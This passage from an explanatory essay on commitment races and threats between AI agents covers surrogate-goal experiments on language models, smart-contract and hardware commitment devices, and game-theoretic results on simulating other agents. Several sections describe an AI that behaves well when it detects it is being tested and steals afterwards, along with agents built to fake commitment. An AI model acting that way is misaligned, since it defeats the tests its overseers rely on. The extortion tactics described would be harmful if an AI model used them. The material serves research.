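Some of the agreed results are lotteries. If both countries write "navy", there is a one-half chance that they fight, and otherwise they settle on joint control. If only one does, it has a two-thirds chance of getting the whole seaway and the other has a one-third chance. Public random numbers would let both countries check that neither has cheated.

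Every payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original payoff plus 2. The countries therefore face the same choice on a different scale, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that they will play it in the same way. If so, neither country does worse, whatever they choose. This also partly answers the worry about higher demands. War becomes less costly, but the advantage of being the only one to send a navy shrinks in the same proportion. (For two navies, Sauerberg and Oesterheld print a payoff of −5.5, from a five-eighths chance of war. The scaling they rely on requires −4, which a one-half chance gives.)

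Such schemes aren't always easy to find. One alternative is "disarmament", in which players promise not to take certain actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether any safe improvement of this kind exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. For token games that allow lotteries, there is a fast method for deciding whether one would help. In a third approach, all players credibly reveal what they would have done by default and jointly commit to something better. A safe improvement then exists whenever default play could lead to a wasteful outcome, but proving what one would have done may be as hard as proving that a surrogate goal is real. Any promise that others can check only afterwards also works only if someone can still punish a breach, and after a major war there may be nobody left to do so.

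### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues published the first experimental test of surrogate goals in April 2026. They wanted language models to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an equally costly threat against the user. The test used 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 generated and the researchers filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn as much of its own money as the rumours would cost him.

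The simplest of the four methods compared was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples, which taught a model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones. The third used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat and respond to the translation. The fourth followed the same steps but used a fine-tuned model to translate.

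Separating the steps deals with a version of Bob's temptation to cheat. A model may be less likely to give in to a threat if its input shows that the threat is harmless, but the model that responds in the third step receives only the translated threat.

| Method | How well responses to surrogate threats matched those to ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when money might burn but nobody has made a threat |
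|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the other methods | Just over 5 percentage points if the model reasons in writing first, more than 10 if it doesn't |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps, with or without a fine-tuned translator | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The last column comes from 1,216 further scenarios that tested for side effects. For example, an agent that cared about burning money in every situation might waste resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. The simple prompt also changed how models responded to ordinary threats, while fine-tuning and the three-step method left those responses nearly unchanged. On standard tests of ability, the prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it didn't affect GPT-4 in the same way. The other methods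 had little or no effect on these tests. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method.

The models were old by the time the results appeared. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and the other models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 refused so many translation requests that the three-step method produced usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The prompts also partly shaped the models' ordinary behaviour. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers wrote instructions that produced more varied and sensible responses.

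The experiment shows that fairly simple methods can produce the behaviour a surrogate goal requires. No agent played the threatener, so it didn't test whether a threatener would believe the goal was real or switch to the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from an agent with a surrogate goal, which would come closer to testing whether the goal leaves both sides' bargaining power unchanged.

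### Slowing the race

Other proposals try to make the race itself less dangerous. Under the "boomerang" protocol, agents would register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, and each commitment would become binding only after a fixed waiting period. Before the deadline at the end of that period, the agent would submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. An agent with a later deadline could make its decision depend on the earlier agent's.

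Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken and the waiting period is one minute. Alice commits to driving straight, and Bob does the same one second later, before he has seen her commitment. During the next minute, he submits the decision "if Alice keeps her commitment, I withdraw mine". She keeps hers, so he swerves. An unconditional decision to drive straight would have been worse for him if she kept her commitment and no better if she withdrew it. It could help him only if she withdrew because she expected it.

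The decisions must stay secret until the deadline, or the agents would race to announce that they had decided. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment. An agent might get around this by paying a trusted intermediary to submit a sealed decision that matches its public statement. The larger difficulty is persuading agents to use the system, since any agent that can bind itself elsewhere can avoid the wait. Alice also keeps the advantage of committing first. An extra rule lets her and Bob negotiate an outcome better for both, but Bob negotiates from the weaker position.

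*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, wouldn't need to rush to commit. It could take its time choosing a sensible commitment and wait to simulate its rival until it had committed.

The essay adds a rule to limit the damage if the resulting commitments clash. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie and leaving the other 49%. Each destroys whatever the other has above 49%, plus another half point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. The extra punishment discourages greedy demands, because without it an agent could demand 70% and still be sure of 49%. The total loss is three times the amount by which the demands exceed 100%, so the loss is small only when the demands are nearly compatible. If both agents had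 demanded 60%, each would have been left with 20%.

The author soon had doubts. On 13 April 2025, he gave the solution a 75% chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to be influenced by it. Three days later, he described a possibly fatal flaw. An agent would gain by adding an exception to its commitment that makes it give way to any rival that bound itself without foreseeing the exception. This wouldn't encourage rivals to be stubborn, since the exception applies only to those that didn't know about it. But if agents adopt such exceptions, those that commit stubbornly without thinking about others will do well, and the race may return. He still thought the rule for dividing the pie could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

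## How cheap credible commitment between AI agents would be

Threats, refusal policies, surrogate goals and conditional promises work only if the other side believes them. The claim that AI agents could commit very cheaply conflates two parts of k, the cost of commitment. An agent has to bind itself, and it has to prove to its rival that it has done so. Some AI agents might be able to bind themselves in seconds. Proving it depends on what the rival can check and is willing to check, and most doubts about cheap commitment concern this proof.

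### Binding and proving

Suppose Alice, an AI, rewrites her code so that she will press the button if Bob refuses to pay, and sends him the new code. Bob has learned very little, because the file may not be the program that controls her. Even if it is, she may be able to change it back after he refuses, or she may have a copy or successor that would act differently.

An agent's program may also fail to determine what the agent does. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda describes two robots that read each other's programs and then press buttons to make their moves. Unless the robots can verify that a program's output controls the arm, neither can rule out that the other will press a different button from the one its program chose. The agenda calls this a "credibility gap". *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson et al., 2023) describes a similar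 gap in what a program perceives. Two cars at a junction could confirm from each other's programs that both will obey the signal. But an owner who altered one car so that it misread "caution" as "go fast" might still get through first.

Leskelä adds that an agent may have secretly changed its surroundings before it made itself readable. If Alice has already cut the wire to the button, her code can order a press that will never happen. Miller and colleagues pointed out that she has a motive for all these tricks.

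The devices that writers have proposed for AI agents bind in different ways, and some hardly bind at all.

| Device | How it binds | Main cost of setting it up | Can the agent undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting its own code or goals | The agent comes to prefer carrying out the threat | An edit for ordinary code, retraining for a neural network | Yes, unless it also gives up the power to edit itself |
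| Showing its code or weights (the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves) | It doesn't bind, but it helps others check | Lost secrets | It can't take back what others have seen, but it can run something else |
| A subagent with instructions that others can audit | A simpler program takes over the decision | Building it and giving it control of the means of harm | Only if the agent can recall or override it |
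| A smart contract | A program on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, carries out its terms automatically | Fees and any deposit | No |
| An automatic trigger | A device does the harm when a sensor reports a refusal | Building it, and the risk of accidents | Only if someone can disarm it |
| A delegate with altered incentives | The delegate gains by carrying out the threat | The delegate's reward and some loss of control | Only by changing the reward or replacing the delegate |

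Rewriting oneself looks like the easiest of these, and proponents of cheap commitment mention it most. However, an agent that can easily edit itself can easily do so again. To bind itself firmly, Alice would have to give up that power, and with it the ability to correct mistakes or adapt to surprises, which could be worth far more than Bob's $1,000. The edit may also be harder than proponents suggest. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda, advanced AI systems are unlikely to have easily identifiable goals and will probably have to signal them through their actions.

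### Reading a neural network

Leskelä defines an agent's commitment ability as its ability to make others' expectations of its future behaviour match its own. By this definition, resolve that nobody else can detect does not add to commitment ability. She looks for an approach that would express many kinds of commitment, work for many kinds of AI, and use resources worth less than the resulting deals. None of her candidates clearly does all three.

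Early writers on AI safety often assumed that advanced AIs would be built on compact, well-understood principles, so one AI could read another's source code and see what it would do. Leskelä thinks this fits poorly with how AI has developed, because developers train large neural networks whose workings may be as messy and opaque as a brain's. AIs trained by different methods may also differ from one another more than people do. People share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living and cooperating with one another. Leskelä therefore thinks people could turn out to be much better at being credible than independently trained AIs, the reverse of what the argument for cheap commitment assumes.

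Even a mind much more capable than ours might struggle to understand a large artificial network by examining it. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped the connections between them, but after years of work they still don't understand most of what the network does. Building an AI out of separate modules would make each part easier to examine, but an agent might still use a harmless-looking module in an underhanded way.

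Leskelä considers several ways around this:

- **Redesign.** Advanced AIs might rebuild themselves to be easier to read, if the trust they gained brought them enough trade. Commitment would then be weak among the first highly capable AIs and stronger among their successors.
- **An arbitrator.** Several agents could jointly build a far more capable system that examines each of them and vouches for its intentions. It would have to rely partly on an agent's origins, its history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour, and it would have to keep growing as the agents improved.
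- **Chains of trust.** If A can read B because they share many modules, and B trusts C because they have a long history, B can vouch for A and C to each other. This costs less, but it depends on which agents happen to be similar or acquainted.

The main objection to the arbitrator is its cost. The agents would pay for it out of what they gain from making credible deals, and Leskelä isn't sure those gains would be large enough. She thinks the expense might be temporary, because the agents may no longer need an arbitrator once they have settled into cooperating. A threatener might need the arbitrator only briefly, but someone would still have to build it first.

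### Testing behaviour instead

One reply to Leskelä is that Bob doesn't need to understand Alice's network. If he has a copy, he can run it in a simulation where he refuses to pay and see whether it presses the button. The worm is a poor comparison on this view, because researchers know which of its neurons connect but not how strongly, so they can't run a copy of its nervous system. Another part of the reply is that examining a network may be easier than hiding an intention in it.

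Simple statistics support this reply more strongly for threats than for promises, because a short series of tests might be enough to make a threat credible but not to make a promise of peace reassuring. As before, Bob does better to pay if the chance that Alice will press is above 10%. If her network presses in all of 30 independent tests, he can be 95% confident that it would press more than 90% of the time in such situations, which is far above that threshold. But if he relies on a promise from Alice *not* to press, a 1% chance that she will break it costs him $100 on average. He would need about 300 tests without a press to be 95% confident that the chance is below 1%.

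These figures assume that the tests are realistic enough for the network to behave as it would in the real situation. If Alice's network can distinguish a simulated refusal from a real one, it can press in every test and still back down when pressing would leave her worse off, so thirty tests would provide no more evidence than one.

Alice's record raises a similar problem. Leskelä points out that if the stakes rise over time, most agents will keep their word while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later, so their early honesty reveals little. One answer is that if honesty over small matters earned no trust, agents would stop bothering with it, and those that remained honest would then stand out. A good record may therefore be somewhat informative, but it doesn't show how an agent will behave when a single betrayal is worth more than all its future dealings.

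Even with a perfect test, Bob would learn only about the network he tested. He would still need to know that this network will be in control when he refuses.

### Proving which model is running

Secure hardware is a partial answer. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes "trusted execution environments", which isolate a computation from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. They can also prove to someone elsewhere that a particular program is running inside them, a process called remote attestation. For an AI model, the proof can include a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the model. In measurements the paper cites, the method slows Nvidia's Hopper chips by at most 7%, which makes it practical for large language models.

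Bob could therefore test a model, note its fingerprint and later check that the same model is running. This could make one important part of proof easy. But Bob can't tell from the fingerprint what the model will do, and other machines might be running other models. To learn anything about the threat from this check, he would also have to verify that the button accepts orders only from the attested program.

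The hardware also has known weaknesses. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that exploit a chip's timing, its memory access patterns, and its speculative execution (starting work before confirming that it is needed). If Alice owns the machine, she has both the best access to it and the most to gain from a false report. The chip also can't rule out a hidden copy of the model elsewhere.

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust the hardware, because a program can produce a short mathematical proof that a given model generated a given output. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that such methods worked for networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model released in 2019, but made them take 10 to 20 times as long to run on an ordinary processor. That figure is three years old and shouldn't be taken as the current slowdown, but it shows how much slower a mathematical guarantee was than a hardware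 one.

Deployed systems usually relied instead on watching for violations and penalising them afterwards. Sun and colleagues warn that this fails when a violation is occasionally very profitable, and they cite incidents in which people exploited this weakness and caused a $20 million loss. Alice's threat has the same weakness on a small scale. If the cost of pressing the button unexpectedly rose to $5,000, she would pay her forfeit of just over $500 instead of pressing it.

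An agent that doesn't want to reveal its model might ask a trusted third party to inspect it and report the result. But Sun and colleagues point out that the agent can bribe the third party to lie, and that it may be impossible for any single agent to prove this. The cost of a reliable inspection therefore includes the cost of keeping the third party honest.

### Contracts that nobody can change

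Smart contracts come closest to making it easy for an agent both to bind itself and to prove that it has. Once a contract is on a blockchain, anyone can read it and nobody, including its creator, can alter it. In Schelling's house-buying example, the seller could pay a third party to cancel the buyer's bet, but a smart contract has no third party to pay.

A Stackelberg leader is a player who commits first, while the others respond. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, proved that giving one player a smart contract is equivalent to making that player the Stackelberg leader. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, give an example involving a threat. One player has a coin, and the other can trigger a nuclear catastrophe that would destroy them both. If the second player deploys a contract that triggers the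 catastrophe unless it receives the coin, the first player hands the coin over. The contract works like Alice's wired button. Landis and Schwartzbach ignore the fees for running a contract, which is reasonable when the stakes are much larger than the fees.

A contract can also respond to other people's contracts. Landis and Schwartzbach explain this with the letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letters order retaliation. A promise to retaliate would then trigger an attack instead of deterring one. In the same way, Alice could threaten to harm Bob for adopting a refusal policy. She wouldn't need to understand his code, because her contract could specify the exact contract he must deploy, check for a match,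 and treat anything else as a refusal.

*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) applies the idea to auctions. Suppose three people want two identical items, which are worth $30, $50 and $70 to them, and they know one another's valuations. Normally the $50 and $70 buyers each bid just over $30 and win, and the seller collects about $60. Suppose instead that the $30 buyer, who would otherwise get nothing, deploys a contract to bid for them. If the others each bid one cent, the contract will bid two cents, so the $30 buyer gets one item and the other two draw lots for the second. If either of them bids more, the contract will bid just over $50.

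| Buyer's valuation | Gain in a normal auction | Gain if everyone obeys the contract | Gain if the contract carries out its threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $0 | $30 | −$20 |
| $50 | $20 | $25 on average | $0 |
| $70 | $40 | $35 on average | $20 |

These figures ignore a few cents. The other two buyers do better by obeying than by triggering the threat, although the third would have preferred that nobody had a contract. The seller loses nearly everything. The contract is a true threat because carrying it out would cost the first buyer $20. The method works when the buyers' valuations are fairly close, and Landis and Schwartzbach find that it can still work if some buyers don't notice the contract. They suggest that such attacks may help predict how advanced AI systems with access to a blockchain would behave.

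The effect can be larger when the leader threatens its competitors. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) models a currency exchange on a blockchain as a row of sellers whom a customer passes in turn. If waiting for the next seller costs the customer 10% of the item's value, the first seller can normally charge only 10% of that value. It can charge the full value by using a contract that commits it to give the item away unless every other seller commits to the full price. The others earn nothing whether they comply or not, so they have no reason to refuse, and the first seller could offer them a small bribe to make sure they comply.

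A group can also make threats. Hajjar (2024), in *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance*, considers an exchange that relies on its users' deposits and whose governing body wants a share of the depositors' income. In his model, a typical fee wouldn't drive depositors away, because traders favour the largest exchange and deposits follow the trade. To deter the governing body from raising the fee, Hajjar designs a contract called the Grim Forker. If the fee rises above a set level, the contract automatically moves the deposits to a fee-free copy of the exchange and locks them there.

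All of these attacks are theoretical and may not work in practice. Landis and Schwartzbach wrote in 2024 that the attack on exchanges was not feasible at the time, partly because most blockchains could execute only a limited range of instructions. Careful design may also prevent some attacks. Landis and Schwartzbach examined two published schemes for holding a buyer's payment until the goods arrive, and found that one resists contracts of this kind. In the other, the seller can force the buyer to dispute a delivery that did arrive and lose a deposit as a result. Checking whether a scheme is safe is computationally hard in general, but there is a fast method for two-player games in which both sides see every move.

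AI agents may also compete to be the Stackelberg leader, the player who commits first. Sun and colleagues expect this, and give the example of an agent flooding a network to block a rival's commitment. They cite simulations in which one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation.

The main limit on smart contracts is that they control only what is on the blockchain. Alice can't make one press her button, but she could deposit $501 in a contract that keeps the money if Bob refuses to pay and she doesn't press, and otherwise returns it. Tying up that sum for a day at 5% interest a year would cost her about seven cents. The contract would need a reliable report of whether Bob paid and whether she pressed. It wouldn't bind her if she could fake the report, or convince Bob unless he could check how the report reached the contract.

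### Why a target might not help

Leskelä concludes that AIs may find it much easier to commit to cooperation than to threats. Many of her methods for making commitments credible need the other side's help. A trading partner has a reason to spend time and computing power checking that an agent will keep its side of a bargain. The target of a threat gains nothing by making the threat believable, and may decline to hear about it. Institutions may also refuse to help with threats. A kidnapper can't hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract binding him to kill his hostages. Similarly, agents that built an arbitrator together could forbid anyone to use it for extortion.

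This argument is strongest when the threatener binds itself only after seeing whether the target will look. Suppose instead that Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that Alice has already wired the button. On average, he loses $500 if he refuses without checking, but $50 if he can check for free and pays only when the threat is real, so he has a good reason to look. Leskelä grants that a threatener could bind itself whether or not anyone was looking, but she considers this unwise because a target that never looks will never pay.

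Smart contracts also weaken the comparison with the kidnapper, since no lawyer or court has to approve them. Bob can still ignore such a contract, but reading it would take him very little effort, and he might find it hard to convince Alice that he hadn't read it.

Secure hardware might help him do that. Schlegel and Sun focus mainly on agents that can prove they have forgotten something. In one of their examples, a mafia demands money from a different business each day and kills any owner who offers too little. A rational mafia gains from the killing only because later victims hear about it and pay more. If all the owners visibly forget the past together, killing no longer builds a reputation, and there is an equilibrium in which they offer little and the mafia accepts. An owner who forgets alone gains nothing, because the others still remember the killing. The owners must also prove that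 nobody kept a copy of the memory, which is as hard for targets as it is for threateners. Forgetting also wouldn't stop a trigger that is already set.

### Simple devices and delegates

Leskelä makes an exception for what she calls "dumber mechanisms". A simple automatic device can be easy to understand from the outside, and it can destroy something even if it can't express the terms of a complicated trade. With the wired button, for example, Bob can see what will happen at noon without understanding Alice's mind or getting help from her or an arbitrator. So the easiest kind of proof to provide may suit threats better than it suits cooperation.

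Her main example is Perimeter, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, which she presumes could respond to sensor data with minimal human involvement. (Reiter, as noted earlier, denies that Perimeter had the power to start a war.) She also remarks that the Soviet government hardly mentioned the system to outsiders, and a system can't deter adversaries who don't know about it. A state can thus take on the expense and danger of binding itself without proving to others that it has done so.

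Automatic systems can also misfire. Leskelä notes that unforeseen details such as unusual weather have brought nuclear powers close to launching by mistake. For a small threat, most of the harm from a misfire falls on the target. If Alice's button fires by accident 2% of the time even when Bob pays, she loses $10 on average and he loses $200. Bob would still do better to pay, because refusing costs him $10,000. Alice therefore has little reason to spend money on a safer device. A threatener that would suffer badly from a misfire, such as a nuclear power, has much more reason to do so.

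Even a simple device may be hard to trust if its builder is clever. Leskelä warns that the builder can arrange the device's surroundings so that it fails when the builder wants it to. If Alice built the device, Bob has to trust the sensor, the wiring and everything they connect to. The greater Alice's advantage in skill, the less he can infer from a device that looks straightforward.

A delegate can respond to a wider range of situations. Leskelä gives the example of a manager whose job is to keep a company in a market regardless of profits. A rival trying to drive the company out can expect the manager to resist even when the owners would prefer to leave. For AI agents, the delegate might be a subagent that carries out threats because its goals or instructions require it to. But the other side has to believe that the delegate has those goals, and if the delegate is as complex as its principal,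 its goals may be just as hard to verify.

Leskelä suggests training a delegate for a single negotiation while the other side, Bob, watches. Bob could then check how the delegate got its goals, as well as how it behaves in tests. This would work best if the delegate also controlled the means of harm. If the principal has to carry out the delegate's decisions, Bob still has to judge whether the principal would do so.

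### Which commitments are cheap now

The evidence supports a low k for a fairly narrow class of threats. Anyone can already put an unalterable program on a public blockchain, deposit money that the program will confiscate if they back down, or wire a simple device to a sensor. Secure hardware can show which model is running, with a modest loss of speed. If a program or simple device can do the harm by itself, and the target can inspect it, a threatener may need little else. The number of valuable things AI agents can threaten this way will depend on how much property and machinery their owners put under automatic control.

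The stronger claim, that an AI could bind all its future conduct by editing itself and convince its rivals that it had, remains a conjecture. Nobody has shown how to prove that a large neural network has a particular intention, that no other copy of it exists, or that an agent has permanently lost the ability to change itself. An arbitrator that could verify these things is also hypothetical.

An experiment could settle much of this. One team would build agents, some committed to carrying out a costly act and others trained to look committed and then back down. A second team of similar ability would inspect the agents and try to tell them apart. The experiment would measure the share of fakes the inspectors catch, and the cost of catching them relative to the demand. Suppose only one threatener in a hundred is committed, and the inspectors always recognise the real ones. They would need to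 catch about 91% of the fakes for Bob to do better by paying when a threat passes inspection. If the button would destroy only $1,250 of his money, they would need to catch more than 99.7%.

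## Whether being readable helps the threatener or the target

Being able to read other agents doesn't necessarily protect an agent from threats, and an agent may gain from being easy to read. Suppose inspectors became so good that Bob could always tell whether Alice had bound herself. He might regret it. Alice's wired button earns her $1,000 only because he can see the wiring. If she knew he couldn't see it, she would have little reason to install it.

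### The advantage of the weaker predictor

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann reports an argument that being readable can help in a contest of threats, even against a better predictor. Suppose an advanced AI can predict a person perfectly but is opaque to them. The person can make a commitment that the AI will see and have to take into account, much as if the person had moved first. The AI can't do the same, because the person can't see its commitments.

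*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives a small example called the Commitment Game. Only the row player can simulate the other player, which means running the other player's code to learn what it will do. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

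Without simulation, the column player does better with L whatever the row player does. The row player therefore plays D and gets 2, while the column player gets 1. But if the column player knows that the row player will simulate it, it does better choosing R. The row player sees this and does best with U, so the row player gets 1 and the column player gets 2. R works like a binding threat, because the column player would rather not play it, and both would get nothing if the row player played D anyway.

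The row player loses half its payoff even though nobody forces it to look. If looking is free, both outcomes are equilibria. If someone pays the row player a little to look, looking becomes its best choice whatever the column player does, and the only remaining equilibrium is the one that is worse for the row player.

The same reasoning applies to Alice and Bob. If only Bob can read Alice, she wires the button and he pays. If only Alice can read Bob, he binds himself to refuse and she leaves him alone. The readable agent gets its way in both cases, but it must be able to bind itself and know that the other is reading it. If Bob can't bind himself, Alice learns that he will pay.

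Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always makes its best response to what it sees, so it never carries out a threat it would rather drop. They acknowledge that this limits their results. In the Commitment Game, a row player known to play D whatever it saw would keep its payoff of 2, because the column player would do best by playing L. The assumption also rules out a refusal policy for Bob. The example shows that reading is dangerous for an agent that adapts to whatever it reads, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that doesn't adapt.

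### When reading helps both sides, or neither

Simulation can also build trust. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, a saver could hand $100,000 to an AI assistant whose maker may have programmed it to steal. If the assistant cooperates, the saver and the maker gain $25,000 each. If it steals, the saver loses the $100,000 and the maker gains $150,000. A saver who can't check whether the assistant will steal doesn't hand over the money.

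Now suppose the saver can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant's code in isolation. In one equilibrium, the saver does this five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly, while the maker programs theft 7% of the time. The saver gains $16,250 on average and the maker $25,000. (Walking away without checking also remains an equilibrium.)

Reading helps here because the commitment the maker would most like to prove, never to steal, also benefits the saver. Alice would most like to prove that she will press the button, but Bob would be better off if she couldn't prove it. Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of the trust result. Apart from a technical condition about ties, it requires that the readable side's best commitment leave both sides better off than any ordinary equilibrium. A successful threat doesn't meet this requirement because it leaves the target worse off.

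Loss of privacy can leave both sides worse off. In a third example, two people can start a business worth 100 to each, and one of them then locks the profits behind a four-letter password. The other partner wouldn't try to guess it, because a wrong guess means jail. But if that partner can easily simulate how the password was chosen, the profits aren't safe, so the business never starts. A target that reveals its code to prove it will refuse threats might likewise expose something worth stealing.

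When two agents mainly need to coordinate, the reader may gain even from a commitment it dislikes. Take the two assistants arranging a meeting, and leave out the third slot. If both randomise, each averages 0.75. If one can read the other, the readable one commits to its favourite slot and the reader gets 1. That is better than 0.75 but worse than the 3 it would have got from its own favourite. (Kovařík and colleagues say that randomising is worse for both players in Chicken too. In the usual version, though, a driver who randomises does better than one who always has to swerve, because the other driver sometimes swerves as well.)

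All these results assume that the simulated agent can't tell a simulation from the real thing. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes an AI that gets 1 by investing a user's money and 3 by stealing it. The user first runs the AI once in simulation and gives it nothing if it steals there. An AI that recognised the simulation would behave well in it, steal afterwards and get 3. One that can't tell the difference does best by stealing a quarter of the time, which earns it 9/8 on average. With these payoffs, two simulated runs would be enough to make never stealing its best policy. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) also finds that repeated tests can give a misaligned agent reason to behave well most or all of the time.

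The same uncertainty could protect Bob. Suppose Alice shows a copy of his agent a wired button, and wires the real one only if the copy pays. An agent that can't tell whether it is the copy loses $1,000 if it always pays and nothing if it always refuses. If it refuses half the time, it loses $2,750 on average, because sometimes the copy pays and the real agent then refuses.

### What looking costs

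Kovařík and colleagues show that agents usually don't simulate more often when simulation gets cheaper. If the programmer charged $1,000 instead of $7,000, the saver would still simulate five times out of six, but the maker would program theft only 1% of the time. Except at a few critical prices, a small change in price affects only the readable side's behaviour. If simulation costs more than the simulator could ever gain from it, both sides act as if it weren't available.

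Any equilibrium of the original game in which neither side randomises also remains an equilibrium unless someone subsidises looking, because an agent that is already sure what the other will do has nothing to learn. Economists had noticed that this undermines commitment. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that even slight noise in observing the first move eliminates the advantage of moving first. Morgan and Vardy (2013) showed that in many standard games, a small cost of looking gives players the same payoffs as if the first move were invisible.

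These findings seem to offer Bob an easy defence, but the defence is unreliable. Suppose that inspecting Alice's wiring costs him $90 and installing it costs her $50. She demands $1,000 whether or not she has wired the button, and if he looks, he pays only if she has. Three patterns of behaviour are then equilibria:

| Pattern | How often Alice wires the button | What Bob does | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
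|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threats | Never | Refuses without looking | $0 | $0 |
| Rare threats | 1% | Looks 37% of the time, otherwise refuses | $0 | $100 |
| Frequent threats | 91% | Looks 5% of the time, otherwise pays | $950 | $1,000 |

Commitment gains Alice nothing if she and Bob settle on no threats, but if they settle on frequent threats, it is worth as much to her as if Bob could see the wiring for free. Either pattern persists as long as both expect it, whatever the price of looking, up to $900. Above that price, the only equilibrium is one without threats, because looking is never worth more than $900 to Bob.

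Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that commitment keeps its value more often in practice than the earlier results suggest. It loses its value only if the second mover is certain, without looking, what the first mover has done. Any doubt about the first mover's rationality, preferences or beliefs makes looking worth something. Even the 5% suspicion in the earlier example would make looking worth $450 to Bob. Morgan and Vardy also find that commitment regains its value if the players aren't fully rational. AI agents that have just met will rarely be certain about each other, so a small inspection cost probably won't protect targets.

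### Randomness that nobody can predict

Reading an agent's code might reveal only the probability of each action, because the agent can choose between actions using random numbers that nobody can predict. This would help Alice with the lottery threat described earlier, in which her device fires after 15% of refusals. Bob always pays her $1,000 if he knows only the odds. If he could predict the draw, he would pay only when the device was going to fire, and she would collect $150 on average.

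*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that hidden draws can also destroy the trust that simulation would otherwise create. In its version of the investment example, both sides gain $20,000 from cooperation, theft moves $100,000 from the investor to the other side, and reading the program costs $2,000. The program's owner might start with a program that always cooperates, then lower the chance of cooperation to 99%, knowing that an investor who has read it will still invest. The owner can keep lowering it to about 83%, where the investor only just breaks even. But reading then no longer pays for itself, so the investor stops reading, the owner has no reason to cooperate, and the deal collapses.

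They prove that this problem arises whenever the readable agent sees the reader's move before choosing its own. The readable agent can commit to respond as aggressively as possible to every move except the one it wants. The reader then gets only the payoff it could have secured anyway, with no gain to offset the resources used for simulation. Simulation therefore can't create an equilibrium that is better for both agents.

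Alice is in a similar position, since she presses her button or not depending on whether Bob has paid. The theorem doesn't strictly cover her, because it excludes responses that leave both sides worse off than necessary, as pressing the button does. But removing this restriction would only give her harsher responses to choose from.

A reader with a good fallback does better. Suppose the investor can also choose a safer arrangement that earns each side $10,000 and risks only $25,000. The investor would switch to it if the program cooperated less than about 88% of the time, so the owner has a reason not to go below that rate, which leaves the investor enough profit to pay for reading. A fallback should also limit threats. If Bob could move all his money out of the button's reach for $300, Alice couldn't get more than $300 from him. Hidden draws also solve the password problem, because someone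 who can read only the odds can't learn a randomly chosen password.

### Refusing to look

Bob could try to escape the threat by refusing to look at Alice's wiring. If she knows that he never pays without looking, and commitment is free, wiring the button gains her money only if he looks more than a third of the time.

A target's ignorance of a commitment protects him only if the threatener knows about it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue more generally that second movers suffer because their rivals know they are informed, not because of the information itself. In their example of two competing firms, the first always commits to high output if the chance that its rival will see this is at least three-quarters, and never does if the chance is two-thirds or less. When the first firm commits, its rival earns 2 instead of 6, even if the rival doesn't see the commitment.

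Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested this with people. Pairs divided 100 points, and both players got nothing if their demands added up to more than 100. The first player made a demand, and the second chose whether to see it before making their own. The table gives the second player's average earnings.

| When the second player decides whether to look | Doesn't look | Looks |
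|---|---|---|
| Before the demand, and the first player knows the decision | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| Before the demand, but the first player doesn't know the decision | 21.4 | 33.7 |
| After the first player has fixed the demand | 25.9 | 34.6 |

Not looking helped the second player only when the first player knew about it before making a demand. First players then asked for 49.6 on average, compared with 63.3 when they knew that the other would look. Players chose whether to look, so these averages don't cleanly measure the effect of looking, but the pattern fits the theory. When the first player knew the decision, more second players chose not to look as they gained practice, rising from fewer than 40% at the start to more than 85% by the end of 15 rounds.

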